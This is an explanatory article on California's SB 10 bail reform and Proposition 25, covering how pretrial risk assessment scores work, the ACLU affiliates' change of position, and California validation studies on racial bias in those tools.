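# The California ACLU affiliates on SB 10 and Proposition 25: bail reform and pretrial risk assessment

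## Money bail in California and how a pretrial risk score works

Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) was a California bill to curb money bail, the practice of releasing an accused person before trial in exchange for a financial guarantee. The three California affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) co-sponsored the bill in 2017, but they opposed it by the time the governor signed a heavily amended version in August 2018. A referendum put the law on hold before it took effect, and voters rejected it in November 2020 by voting down Proposition 25.

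Much of the dispute was over what should replace money bail. SB 10 relied on pretrial risk assessment tools, which are formulas that score how likely a released person is to miss court or be arrested again. Amendments to the bill gave those scores a larger role in deciding who stayed in jail.

### From arrest to release

A person arrested for a minor offence in California may be released without going to jail after signing a citation, which counts as a promise to come to court. For more serious offences, the police take the person to the county jail for booking, where staff record the arrest. Jail officials can still release some lower-level arrestees on a signed promise, as Tafoya (2015) explained in *Pretrial Detention and Jail Capacity in California*, a report for the Public Policy Institute of California.

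Everyone else must either pay bail or wait for a judge to decide on their release, and paying is usually quicker. The judges of each county adopt a bail schedule, which lists an amount for each offence. For many offences, a person can pay that amount and leave before any court appearance. *Proposition 25* (2020), the Legislative Analyst's Office's guide to the measure for voters, reported that the Los Angeles County schedule set bail at $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home.

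Someone who can give the court the full $20,000 generally gets it back after attending court as required. Nearly all Californians who post bail use a bail bond instead. A bail agent charges a fee, typically no more than 10 percent of the bail, and promises to pay the court the full amount if the client fails to appear. On the forgery charge the fee would be up to $2,000, and the agent keeps it even if the client attends every hearing and is innocent. The agent pays the court nothing if the client is back in custody within 180 days of the court's decision that bail is owed, and the Legislative Analyst's Office noted that courts collect the bail in only a small number of cases. In 2018 the industry issued about $6 billion in bonds and took in about $560 million in fees.

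People who haven't paid bail stay in jail until arraignment, the first court appearance, where the judge tells them the charges and reviews their custody. State law requires arraignment within 48 hours of arrest, excluding Sundays and holidays. The judge can keep the scheduled bail, change it, or release defendants on their own recognizance, which requires a signed promise to return but no payment. The judge may also add conditions to this release, such as electronic monitoring. Defendants who aren't released this way and can't post bail return to jail, possibly until the case is over.

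According to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis *SB 10* (2017), a judge choosing among these had to consider the defendant's ties to the community, record of missed court dates, possible sentence, and any threats or violence. Tafoya pointed out that the law gave judges no method for weighing these factors and didn't require different judges to weigh them the same way.

Reformers in 2017 relied on two statistics. Senator Robert Hertzberg, who wrote SB 10, told the committee that median bail in California was $50,000, five times the national median, and that about 60 percent of people in the state's jails were awaiting trial or sentencing. Both match figures in Tafoya's report, which the ACLU of Northern California (2017) cited in its material on bail. The figures were already somewhat old. The median came from felony cases in large urban counties between 2000 and 2009, and the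 jail share (62 percent, or roughly 50,000 beds) was for September 2014.

Neither number shows how many people were in jail because they couldn't afford bail. The 60 percent includes, for instance, people already convicted and waiting for a sentence. Still, judges in Tafoya's data had refused bail to only 5 percent of felony defendants, compared with 6 percent in the rest of the country, so refusals can't explain why California held so many more people before trial. Tafoya attributed the difference partly to higher bail amounts and partly to defendants' records. More recently, the Vera Institute of Justice (2023), a research and reform group, reported that 75 percent of people in California jails in 2021 had pending charges without a conviction, and that median bail in Los Angeles County in 2022 was $235,000.

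The bail agents' trade association told the Senate committee that relatives who co-sign a bond stand to lose their own money if the defendant doesn't return to court. This is a plausible argument for money bail, and Tafoya's figures give it some support, since repeated missed court dates in California were especially common among people released without paying. But although California detained more people than the rest of the country, its rates of missed court dates and of new arrests for nonviolent felonies were no lower. It did have fewer new arrests for violent felonies, though Tafoya thought it might have achieved this by jailing many people who could have been supervised instead.

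Hertzberg cited research in which defendants detained before trial were 25 percent more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were free. The ACLU of Northern California cited a study of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, that linked detention to a 30 percent increase in felonies in the 18 months after the bail hearing.

### When a judge may refuse bail

California's constitution has guaranteed a right to bail since 1849. Under the current text, article I, section 12, a person "shall be released on bail by sufficient sureties" (a surety is someone who answers for the defendant's return), with three exceptions. The first covers capital crimes. The second covers felonies involving violence or sexual assault, if the court finds a substantial likelihood that release would result in great bodily harm to others. The third covers any felony, if the defendant has threatened someone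 with great bodily harm and the court finds a substantial likelihood that the defendant would carry out the threat. All three exceptions require strong evidence of the charged offence. For the second and third, the court must also make its findings about danger by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than more-likely-than-not.

The list doesn't include a high risk of skipping court or of committing more thefts. In practice, judges could get around this by setting bail at a sum the defendant could not raise, which had the same effect as refusing bail.

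Throughout the fight over SB 10, it was also unclear whether judges could refuse bail only in the cases listed in section 12. In 2008 voters had added another bail provision, section 28(f)(3), under which a person "may" be released on bail and public safety comes first. Some prosecutors read "may" as permission to refuse bail in other cases too. The California Supreme Court did not settle the question until April 2026, in the case of a man who had tried to pay for a hamburger with six credit cards, three of which other people had lost. The trial judge first set bail at $75,000 and later, after noting the man's 64 earlier convictions, refused bail altogether.

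Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) held for a unanimous court in *In re Kowalczyk* that, outside capital cases, judges can refuse bail only on the grounds in section 12, and that the trial judge had been wrong to refuse it without checking whether those grounds applied. The court also limited judges' ability to get around this rule by setting bail too high. The amount must generally be one that the defendant can reasonably attain, though it needn't be comfortable to pay. Guerrero left open some unusual cases, such as a wealthy defendant who is likely to flee.

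### The score as a points table

A pretrial risk assessment tool gives the judge a score to consider along with the charge and the lawyers' arguments. Staff answer a short list of questions about the defendant, each answer earns points, and the score is the total. Tafoya reported a consensus among researchers that such scores were more consistent and more accurate than professional judgement alone. Whether the scores are racially biased became one of the main disputes over SB 10.

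One tool used in California is the Public Safety Assessment, developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes how researchers examined 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine facts that best predicted what people did after release. Race, ethnicity and geography are not among the nine. The tool assigns separate points to predict failure to appear, a new arrest of any kind, and a new arrest for a violent offence. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

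A policy brief on the 2017 bill by Gerchick, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, *Improving the California Bail Reform Act*, works through two of these scales for an imaginary defendant. The defendant is 25, has just been arrested on a drug charge, has two earlier drug convictions and has missed court twice. The authors belonged to the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, and they supported the bill's use of risk tools while asking for changes to it. With the point values from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the tool's official guide, the failure-to-appear scale comes out like this:

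| Question | Points available | This defendant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at arrest? | No 0, yes 1 | No | 0 |
| Any earlier conviction? | No 0, yes 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Missed court in the past two years? | Never 0, once 2, twice or more 4 | Twice | 4 |
| Missed court more than two years ago? | No 0, yes 1 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | | **5** |

Four of the five points come from one line, and that line depends on dates. The Stanford brief doesn't say when the defendant missed court, but its total works only if both occasions fell within the past two years. Had both been older, they would have earned one point between them and the total would have been 2. (The brief also prints 1 point for a single recent missed date where the official table has 2, which makes no difference to someone who missed two.)

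The scale for new violent crime asks mostly different questions:

| Question | Points available | This defendant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the current charge violent? | No 0, yes 2 | No | 0 |
| Violent charge and aged 20 or younger? | No 0, yes 1 | No | 0 |
| Another charge pending at arrest? | No 0, yes 1 | No | 0 |
| Any earlier conviction? | No 0, yes 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions? | None 0, one or two 1, three or more 2 | None | 0 |
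| **Total** | **7** | | **1** |

So the same person scores 5 out of 7 for missing court and 1 out of 7 for violence. The missed court dates add no points to the violence score. The second drug conviction adds no points to either score, because the tool counts only whether the person has any conviction.

If a tool added the two scales together, this defendant would score 6 points out of 14. A 40-year-old charged with assault who has three earlier violent convictions, no pending charge and a perfect record of coming to court would also score 6, with 5 points for violence and 1 for failure to appear. A judge who saw only the total couldn't tell the two defendants apart. Yet the first might need only a text message reminder the day before the hearing, which would do nothing about the danger from the second.

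Real combined tools use their own weights, but they have the same defect. Gerchick and colleagues reported that some tools then in use in California produced a single score for "any failure", and they wanted SB 10 to prohibit this. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022), which publishes the Public Safety Assessment, forbids a single score for that tool and requires users to report its three scores separately.

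### Score, cut-off and consequence

The answers alone determine the defendant's score of 5 out of 7, so anyone with the same table and court record should get the same total.

Someone has to choose the score at which a defendant is labelled high-risk. Gerchick and colleagues call 5 out of 7 a high risk and 1 out of 7 a low one. In the official guide, points for failure to appear are converted to a scale from 1 to 6, on which 5 points becomes a 5, and 4 points on the violence scale triggers a warning flag. Past cases can show how many people with a given score went on to miss court, but deciding how many is too many depends on how one weighs a missed hearing against a person's weeks in jail. If one county calls 5 and above "high" and its neighbour starts at 6, the same defendant is high-risk in the first county and medium-risk in the second.

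A legislature or a court can write the rule that decides what happens to a person with a given risk score or label, and can change that rule without changing the formula. *How the PSA Works*, a page from the publisher of the Public Safety Assessment, tells courts to use a locally developed "Release Conditions Matrix", a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. In an example in a Fresno County leaflet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, someone with a 5 for failure to appear and a 6 for new arrest is released with pretrial services, which can mean check-ins and other supervision. Under the law that went before voters in 2020, a person rated high-risk would have stayed in jail at least until arraignment.

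The constitution also limits that choice. As the court now reads section 12, a judge couldn't refuse bail to the 25-year-old, no matter how high the failure-to-appear score, because the case involves no violence or threat.

### The ACLU in California

Most states have one ACLU affiliate, but California has three: Northern California, Southern California, and San Diego and Imperial Counties, which split from Southern California in 1988. According to the ACLU, affiliates are autonomous and separately incorporated, and each has an executive director who reports to an elected board. The three have run a joint legislative office in Sacramento since the mid-1960s and often work on statewide matters as the "ACLU of California", according to the Southern California affiliate's *About Us*. Each board can still take its own position on a ballot measure.

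## From sponsor to opponent of SB 10, December 2016 to August 2018

SB 10 relied on risk scores while the ACLU was still one of its sponsors. When Senator Hertzberg introduced the bill on 5 December 2016, it contained only findings and a statement of intent, according to *Bill Text* (2016) from LegiScan, a legislation-tracking service. Rob Bonta introduced an identical bill, AB 42, in the Assembly. The detailed provisions came in early 2017. According to the Senate Committee on Public Safety, SB 10 had nine sponsors by April, including the ACLU of California, the state's public defenders' association, the union SEIU California, and Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community group that works with the families of people facing charges.

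### The bill the ACLU sponsored

The 2017 bill would have required each county to set up a pretrial services agency. Its staff would score most people soon after booking and send a report to an on-call judge. The judge would order release, either on a signed promise alone or with conditions. In most misdemeanour cases, the agency would have to release the person on a signed promise. A person arrested for a violent felony would have to wait for a hearing, and staff would prepare a score only if the defence asked for one.

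Judges could use the risk score to choose conditions of release, but not to decide whether to hold someone until trial. A prosecutor who wanted someone held had to file a motion, and the judge could grant it only in the cases that section 12 of the constitution lists. The text of AB 42, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2017), barred judges from considering the risk assessment at the hearing on that motion. If the judge denied the motion, staff would run the risk assessment tool to help choose the conditions of release.

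Money bail remained, but only as a last resort. A judge had to consider release without conditions, then the least restrictive nonmonetary conditions, and could set bail only if neither would get the defendant back to court. The judge then had to set an amount the defendant could pay without hardship and without borrowing or buying a bond, which would probably have left bail agents with few customers.

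AB 42 also required the tools to be equally accurate across racial groups and genders. They couldn't count arrests that hadn't led to a conviction, or a person's job, education or housing. They had to distinguish people who deliberately skipped court from people who missed it for other reasons. Each county had to publish its tool's factors and weights, along with the data behind its validation studies, which check a tool's predictions against what released people did. Counties also had to report, by race and gender, how many people they released and how many of those missed court or committed new crimes.

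In a February 2018 fact sheet, the ACLU of Northern California was still promoting SB 10, partly because the bill regulated risk tools so that they wouldn't worsen racial disparities.

The Senate passed the bill on 31 May 2017 by 26 votes to 11, with two Republicans in favour, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. The Assembly's public safety committee approved it 4–2 in July. By then Hertzberg had made some concessions to prosecutors and judges. According to his press release, which the Davis Vanguard published as *Key Changes Allow Bail Reform Legislation to Pass Assembly Public Safety Committee*, the new text made clear that risk assessment tools could still use criminal history, and it let judges charge defendants who could afford it for pretrial services.

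### What the judges wanted

The Judicial Council, the rule-making body of California's courts, set out its objections to the bill in a letter to the committee on 30 June 2017, *Senate Bill 10 (Hertzberg), as amended March 27, 2017* (2017). It agreed in principle with moving from money bail towards risk assessment, but thought the bill took too much discretion away from judges, who would have to give reasons whenever they departed from the agency's recommendations. Courts would also have to report how often judges followed those recommendations, which the council saw as pressure on judges to agree with them.

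The council's main complaint about detention was that the bill based it on the charge instead of the risk. The council wanted judges to be able to hold defendants who, "whatever their current charge, score in the highest risk levels", if no conditions could make release safe. It also pointed to an awkward result of keeping money bail as a last resort. If a defendant was very likely to flee but hadn't hurt or threatened anyone, and no other condition would work, the judge had to set bail the defendant could afford.

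This was a fair criticism of the bill's design, but it was also partly a complaint about the constitution, because the bill copied its list of cases in which a defendant could be detained from section 12, whose scope was still in dispute.

The council also objected that a law dictating which facts a tool may use could make the tool less accurate. It believed that only the Public Safety Assessment, the tool with the points tables described earlier, met the bill's requirements.

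Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who chaired the council, had meanwhile appointed a group to study pretrial detention. In October 2017 it made ten recommendations. Several, such as pretrial services in every county and a validated risk tool, matched the 2017 bill. It also recommended expanding "risk-based" preventive detention, meaning detention until trial with no option of paying for release.

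In 2017 Governor Jerry Brown and the Chief Justice committed to working with the Legislature on bail reform and finishing it in 2018, as the ACLU of San Diego & Imperial Counties noted in *Bail* (2018). The official history in LegiScan's *CA SB10* shows no action on the bill from September 2017 until 15 August 2018. During that time the bill's authors were negotiating with reform groups, bail lobbyists and judges from the Chief Justice's group, according to Courthouse News' *Brown Signs End of Money Bail System in California*.

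The judges had strong influence in these talks because Brown had made his support for the bill depend on theirs, as The Appeal reported in *California could soon end money bail, but at what cost?*. On 16 August 2018 the Judicial Council wrote to Hertzberg to support the bill with the amendments he proposed that day, which it said incorporated the group's recommendations. Anne Irwin, director of the advocacy group Smart Justice California, told The Appeal that the council and the Chief Justice "got the pretrial structure that they wanted".

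### The 2018 act, step by step

The 2017 bill had kept money bail as a last resort, but the 2018 act abolished it entirely. The California Attorney General's Office's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018) contains the act's full text.

For most misdemeanours, the jail had to release the person within 12 hours of booking, without a risk assessment. The exceptions included people accused of domestic violence, stalking or repeated drunk driving, and people who had another case pending. The Los Angeles Times reported that counties could narrow the list of qualifying misdemeanours, but the signed text allows local rules only for medium-risk defendants.

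Everyone else got a score and a label:

- **Low risk.** Staff had to release the person before arraignment, normally within 24 hours of booking and without asking a judge.
- **Medium risk.** Staff followed a rule written by the local court. The rule could exclude more offences from early release, but it couldn't exclude all medium-risk defendants.
- **High risk.** Neither staff nor a judge could release the person before arraignment.

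Staff couldn't grant this early release to some people even if they had a low score, including anyone arrested for a violent felony or anyone with three warrants for missing court in the past year. A judge could review some of these cases before arraignment if the local court allowed it.

At arraignment, however, the judge had to release even a high-risk defendant, with the least restrictive conditions that would work, unless the prosecutor filed a motion for detention. The prosecutor could file one if the alleged crime involved violence, a threat or a weapon, or if the defendant was on parole or formal probation, had another felony case pending, or had intimidated a victim or witness. The act also allowed a motion if there was "substantial reason to believe" that no conditions would protect the public or get the defendant back to court. This ground could cover almost anyone whom a prosecutor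 considered risky, including someone whose only problem was missing court.

If the judge kept the defendant in jail after such a motion, the detention hearing had to follow within three court days. In deciding whether to keep the defendant in jail until then, the judge had to give "significant weight" to the assessment by the staff who ran the risk tool. The judge could also consider the staff's recommendation at the hearing, which the 2017 bill had banned judges from doing.

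Section 1320.20 of the act created a rebuttable presumption of detention. This meant that the judge would start from the view that no conditions could make release safe, and the defence would have to show otherwise. The presumption applied if there was probable cause to believe that the defendant had committed a violent felony, or another felony involving violence, threats, a weapon or likely serious injury. It also applied to a defendant whom the assessment rated high-risk to public safety, but only in combination with at least one of these facts:

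- a conviction for a serious or violent felony in the past five years
- committing the current crime while awaiting sentence for a violent one
- intimidating a victim or witness
- being on parole or formal probation at the time of arrest

A high score alone therefore didn't trigger the presumption. The Appeal reported that it did, and treated a recent violent conviction and supervised probation as separate triggers. Even the official summary printed above the act in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018) suggests that a recent violent conviction was enough, but the section itself also requires the high-risk rating.

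With or without the presumption, a judge could order detention until trial only on clear and convincing evidence that no conditions would reasonably assure public safety or the defendant's return to court. Section 1320.20 doesn't specify how a judge who starts by presuming that no conditions would suffice should then require clear and convincing evidence of it. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with section 12, because for a violent felony it required only probable cause that the defendant committed the crime, not proof that release would be dangerous.

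The act did require that detention be permitted by the state constitution. Under the California Supreme Court's 2026 reading of section 12, this requirement would have limited final detention orders to roughly the same cases as the 2017 bill. The act and the bill would have differed more in the days before a final order.

### The same defendant under both versions

The 25-year-old from the points table had a drug charge and scored 5 out of 7 for missing court and 1 out of 7 for violence. Suppose the charge is a felony. Under the 2018 act, the Chief Justice would have chosen a state panel of four experts on risk scores and three judicial officers to decide which scores counted as high. The act defined "high risk" as a significant risk of either missing court or committing a new crime. If the panel had counted a 5 for missing court as high, the 25-year-old would have been labeled high risk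 even if the tool's separate score for any new arrest was not high.

| Stage | 2017 bill | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| After booking | An on-call judge sees the score and orders release, with or without conditions | The defendant stays in jail until arraignment |
| Arraignment, if still in jail | Release with the least restrictive conditions, or affordable bail if those won't work | Release with the least restrictive conditions, unless the prosecutor seeks detention |
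| Can the prosecutor seek detention? | No, because the case involves no violence or threat | Yes, on the general ground |
| Detention hearing | None | Within three court days if in jail, with no presumption of detention |

Under the 2018 act, a defendant could spend two days in jail before arraignment and three more court days waiting for the hearing, or about a week in total if a weekend fell in between. The defendant could lose a job in that time, even though, on the 2026 reading of section 12, the judge would then have to release them.

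The outcome would also depend on choices unrelated to the defendant. If the cut-off were higher, the local court's rule for medium-risk defendants would determine whether staff could release this defendant before arraignment. If the charge were a misdemeanour, the defendant would be released within 12 hours without anyone calculating a score.

### From neutral to opposed in four days

The ACLU of California withdrew its sponsorship and support on 16 August, the day Hertzberg unveiled the amendments, and declared itself neutral. In a statement published by the ACLU of Southern California, Natasha Minsker, who directed the state organisation's policy centre, praised Hertzberg for a bill that would "effectively eliminate" the commercial bail industry. But she wanted data that would let outsiders check for racial bias, support for independent pretrial agencies, and stronger due process protections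 for all Californians "no matter where they live".

The text of the act supports much of this. Courts had to report releases and detentions by risk level, but the required data didn't include race. The rules for medium-risk defendants could differ between counties. The act was more mixed on independence. Courts could use their own employees to run the assessments, but they couldn't hire an agency whose main job was making arrests. The Los Angeles Times nevertheless reported, in *Proposal to radically overhaul California's bail system advances in Legislature*, that county probation departments would oversee the work.

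On 20 August the ACLU came out against the bill. This time the statement came from the executive directors of all three affiliates, Abdi Soltani, Hector Villagra and Norma Chávez Peterson, and the ACLU of Southern California also published it. The directors said that the bill couldn't promise a substantial reduction in detention and didn't provide enough due process or protection against racial bias. They also objected to its "overly broad presumption of preventative detention", which Minsker hadn't mentioned four days earlier. They explained their change of position only as the result of "further serious consideration".

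The Appeal reported that Human Rights Watch, the California Public Defenders Association and the NAACP had already dropped their support, within days of the new draft's circulation, and that Smart Justice California had become neutral. Silicon Valley De-Bug withdrew as a sponsor and told Hertzberg that his bill had turned risk scores from a guide to release conditions into "a key determinant of release or detention". It also complained that the amendments had removed the requirements for race data and transparency. The bail industry also opposed the new draft.

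Human Rights Watch attacked the risk assessments themselves as racially biased. The ACLU's position was narrower, and it didn't mention risk tools by name in either of its first two statements. When Brown signed the act on 28 August, the three directors said in a statement from the ACLU of Southern California that they were disappointed, and that the act didn't sufficiently address racial bias in pretrial decisions. They asked lawmakers to follow through on Hertzberg's commitment to tackle bias in the tools with new legislation. That request fits better with the ACLU's support for the 2017 bill, which required risk scores but tightly limited what judges could do with them, than with a wish for courts to stop using the tools.

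### Why some supporters stayed

The amended bill passed the Assembly on 20 August by 42 votes to 31, one more than it needed, and the Senate the next day by 26 to 12, according to LegiScan. (The Los Angeles Times had reported the Assembly vote as 41–27 that evening.)

The bill's remaining supporters argued that California already detained people before trial and chose them by wealth. "We have a form of pretrial detention now, it is called bail," Hertzberg told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times. The act would end that system and send most people accused of misdemeanours home within hours. Assemblymember David Chiu conceded in the debate that it "might not be the perfect bill", but supporters doubted that they would soon get another chance.

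It is harder to say whether the act would have reduced the number of people in jail. The Appeal cited two places with opposite results. New Jersey's jail population fell by 20 percent after the state abolished cash bail in 2017 and gave judges risk scores. After Baltimore judges were told not to set bail that people couldn't afford, they detained more people outright, which raised the jail population over the following year. New Jersey is the better comparison because the act was also built around risk scores, but New Jersey's law presumed release for a relatively broad group of defendants. In that respect it was closer to the 2017 bill than to the act.

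Irwin also worried that judges would be nervous about releasing people, because voters had just recalled a California judge over a sentence that many considered too lenient. Opponents also pointed out that money bail, despite its faults, lets some people leave jail quickly. Pete White of the Los Angeles Community Action Network told the Los Angeles Times that without money bail, undocumented people would spend longer in custody, where immigration agents could find them.

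The remaining supporters expected to fix some of these problems later. SEIU and Californians for Safety and Justice, both original sponsors, wanted to help shape how counties applied the act. Senator Holly Mitchell also feared that risk tools could produce worse outcomes for marginalised communities, but Courthouse News reported that she took comfort in an independent analysis of racial bias planned for 2023. The act was due to take effect on 1 October 2019, so lawmakers had a little over a year to pass the legislation on biased tools that Hertzberg had promised.

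## The argument that risk scores carry racial bias, and the evidence

When the ACLU of California sponsored SB 10, it described racial bias in risk tools as something the law could control. By 2020, one of its affiliates was calling the tools racist.

### How the ACLU's argument changed

The ACLU of Northern California also said money bail was racially biased, in the same fact sheet where it promised to regulate risk tools. It said studies from across the country had found that courts set bail more often, and at higher amounts, for Black and Latino people than for white people. Black and Latino people were twice as likely to be in jail awaiting trial.

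Others had already rejected the tools. Human Rights Watch (2017) advised two reform groups against them in July of that year. In July 2018 more than 100 organisations signed a statement urging courts to end money bail without adopting risk tools (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Pretrial Risk Assessments*). The national ACLU signed it, as its deputy legal director Jeffery Robinson confirmed in the coalition's press release, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. None of the three California affiliates is listed as a signatory, but Silicon Valley De-Bug, another sponsor of SB 10, is.

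The statement also set conditions for courts that used the tools anyway:

- A tool must never recommend detention. If it doesn't recommend release, the defendant gets a prompt hearing with a lawyer.
- Courts must not label anyone "high risk", and must express predictions as the chance of success.
- Independent data scientists must check the tool regularly, and defence lawyers must be able to challenge the facts behind a score.
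- If a tool doesn't measurably reduce the number of people in jail before trial, the court must stop using it until someone has fixed it.

The 2018 act violated the first two conditions in substance, because it wrote the label "high risk" into law and kept people with that label in jail until arraignment. The 2017 bill came closer to meeting them, since under it judges couldn't use a score to justify detention. It is unclear whether the national statement influenced the California affiliates, who turned against SB 10 the following month.

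The ACLU of Southern California's *Vote For Our Future* (2020), a guide that recommended a No vote on Proposition 25, used the strongest language. It called the tools "racist algorithms" and said they were "not scientific and objective". The ACLU of Northern California had asked for better rules, but rules wouldn't help much if the tools were inherently racist. The guide spent one paragraph on the measure and gave no evidence.

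The phrase "racist algorithms" can refer to several claims, each of which could be true without the others. Police and court records may reflect unequal policing. A tool that predicts arrests doesn't necessarily predict crimes. The label "high risk" may hide a fairly modest probability, and a score may make a decision to jail someone look more scientific than it is.

### What an arrest measures

The Public Safety Assessment doesn't count race, but eight of its nine factors come from the current case or the defendant's record, and the ninth is age. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, its members will tend to get more points.

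The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) reported 7,104 arrests per 100,000 Black Californians, compared with 2,881 for Latino and 2,534 for white Californians. These rates can't prove unequal policing, because they would also reflect any differences in how often people commit crimes. The council cited better evidence from a national study of traffic stops, which found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after sunset, when officers couldn't easily see a driver's race, and that police searched Black and Latino drivers on weaker grounds than white drivers. Other research found that differences in drug offending couldn't explain the racial gap in drug arrests.

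This is good evidence for the claim about unequal policing, at least for some offences. Vehicle and drug offences each made up about a quarter of jail bookings in the council's data. Studies of traffic stops and drug arrests are much less informative about violent crime.

Researchers also usually judge a tool by whether it predicts new arrests. Los Angeles County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) found a new arrest in 37.2 percent of cases in which the defendant was released. Only 15.6 percent had a new arrest that led to charges, and 11.3 percent had one that led to a conviction. Some of the gap comes from unfinished cases and incomplete court records, but arrests are still a poor measure of proven crime.

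A programme's apparent success can depend on the measure used. In June 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court was in a dispute with the nonprofit that runs the city's pretrial services. The nonprofit reported a "safety rate" of 94 percent for 2025, counting against it only clients who were later arraigned on a new charge or violation. The court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) counted arrests instead and got 69.5 percent. The court didn't know when each client had left the programme, which may explain part of the difference.

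The ACLU's allies were right that these tools predict arrests rather than crimes, though the predictions still have some value. Gerchick and colleagues, who supported using risk tools, thought arrests were an especially poor guide to minor street crime and wanted scores to predict only violent or other serious crimes.

### Why two tests of fairness can disagree

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 people in Group A and 500 in Group B are later arrested again. A tool flags 60 percent of those people in advance. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags are arrested again.

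| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 200 |
| Flags that are correct | 180 of 300 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| People without a new arrest who get a flag | 120 of 700 (17%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

The tool is fair by the test statisticians call predictive parity, because a flag means the same thing in both groups. But someone in Group B who would have stayed out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a similar person in Group A, which makes the tool quite unfair by another test.

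The tool treats the groups the same way. It makes two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so Group B, which has more new arrests, gets more wrong flags. Group B also has fewer people without a new arrest, which further raises the percentage of those people who are wrongly flagged.

The tool could make only about 86 wrong flags in Group B if it were to reduce false alarms there to 17 percent while still flagging 300 people correctly. About 78 percent of its flags in Group B would then be correct, compared with 60 percent in Group A, so a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of arrest in both groups. When groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise the accuracy of its flags, the rate of false alarms and the share of future arrests it predicts all at the same time.

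The 2018 civil rights statement named both tests and left each jurisdiction to choose between them. But both tests judge a score by whether the person is arrested again. If Group B had more arrests only because police watched it more closely, a tool could pass either test and still overstate how much crime the group commits.

### What California's tests found

SB 36, the legislation Hertzberg had promised, came in October 2019. It requires agencies that use a pretrial risk tool to validate it at least every three years. According to LegiScan's *CA SB36*, the validation must test for accuracy and for bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

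In *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, one of the most detailed studies, Skog and Lacoe examined 9,881 cases from 2016 to 2019 in which the defendant was released before the case ended. They left out 3,530 people who stayed in jail throughout, since no one could observe what they would have done if released.

The results for the tool's violence warning flag were much like the example above. About 36 percent of flagged Black people and 35 percent of flagged white people had a new arrest for violence. Among people who had such an arrest, the flag caught similar shares, 26 percent of Black people and 24 percent of white people. But new violent arrests were more common among Black people overall (23 percent against 15 percent). Among people with no such arrest, false alarms were also more common for Black people (14 percent against 8 percent).

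The scale for new arrests of any kind is harder to defend. The next table uses the researchers' cutoff for high risk, a score of 4 or more out of 6. The second and third rows are calculated from the researchers' case counts.

| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 3,899 | 2,401 | 2,864 |
| Had a new arrest | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| Scored as high risk | 54% | 33% | 44% |
| High-risk people who had a new arrest | 63% | 68% | 66% |
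| People without a new arrest who scored as high risk | 46% | 24% | 33% |

Here the groups had almost the same arrest rate, so different arrest rates can't explain most of the gap in false alarms. The tool rated many more Black people as high risk. Of the California results, this one most strongly supports the charge of racial bias.

Yet this scale passed the study's main test of racial bias, calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest, whatever their race. Skog and Lacoe found no statistically significant difference between Black and white people at any score. Both results are possible because the scale was a weak predictor. Black defendants had higher scores, but a higher score raised the chance of a new arrest only gradually. If you picked one person who had a new arrest and one who didn't, the first would have the higher score about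 62 percent of the time, or 59 percent if both were Black, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The cut-off also makes a large difference. If only scores of 5 and 6 counted as high risk, the study's figures imply that false alarms would fall to about 16 percent for Black people and 12 percent for white people, but the tool would identify only about a quarter of those who were arrested again.

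Los Angeles used the same tool but got different results. The county's study covered March to December 2020, an unusual year, and included only people whose cases had finished, so it probably overrepresents cases that ended quickly.

| What happened after release | Black people compared with white people at the same score, San Francisco | The same comparison, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | Less often at scores 2 to 4 | More often in the middle of the scale |
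| Any new arrest | No significant difference | Less often at middle and high scores |
| New arrest for violence | Same rate with the flag, more often without it | More often in one analysis, no clear difference in another |

Some of these differences are large. In San Francisco, 49 percent of Black defendants who scored 4 for failure to appear attended every hearing, compared with 32 percent of white defendants with the same score. A judge who relied on that score would have overestimated the Black defendants' risk relative to the white defendants'. In Los Angeles, a judge who relied on the score would have underestimated it.

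The Judicial Council studied four tools in its pilot counties and found that all of them distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people in every racial group. In many cases, however, the same score meant different risks for different groups. The errors varied by county and outcome, but often overstated the risk for Black people and women. SB 36 doesn't specify how a county should respond to such a result. The council pointed out that a county may have to choose between keeping a flawed tool and dropping it.

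Results elsewhere have been more favourable. Most of the validation studies listed in NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), compiled by an association of pretrial agencies, found no racial bias. But a tool can pass a calibration test and still produce different false alarm rates for different racial groups, as San Francisco's did. The list also includes a 2021 finding of no racial bias in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, but Severson and Ferguson later suggested, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (2024), that the county reconsider using the violence flag for Black defendants.

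### How risky is "high risk"?

Whether the label overstates the risk depends on what the tool predicts. The rates were substantial for two outcomes in San Francisco, where 74 percent of people with the top score for new arrests were arrested again, and 69 percent of those who scored 5 for failure to appear missed at least one hearing.

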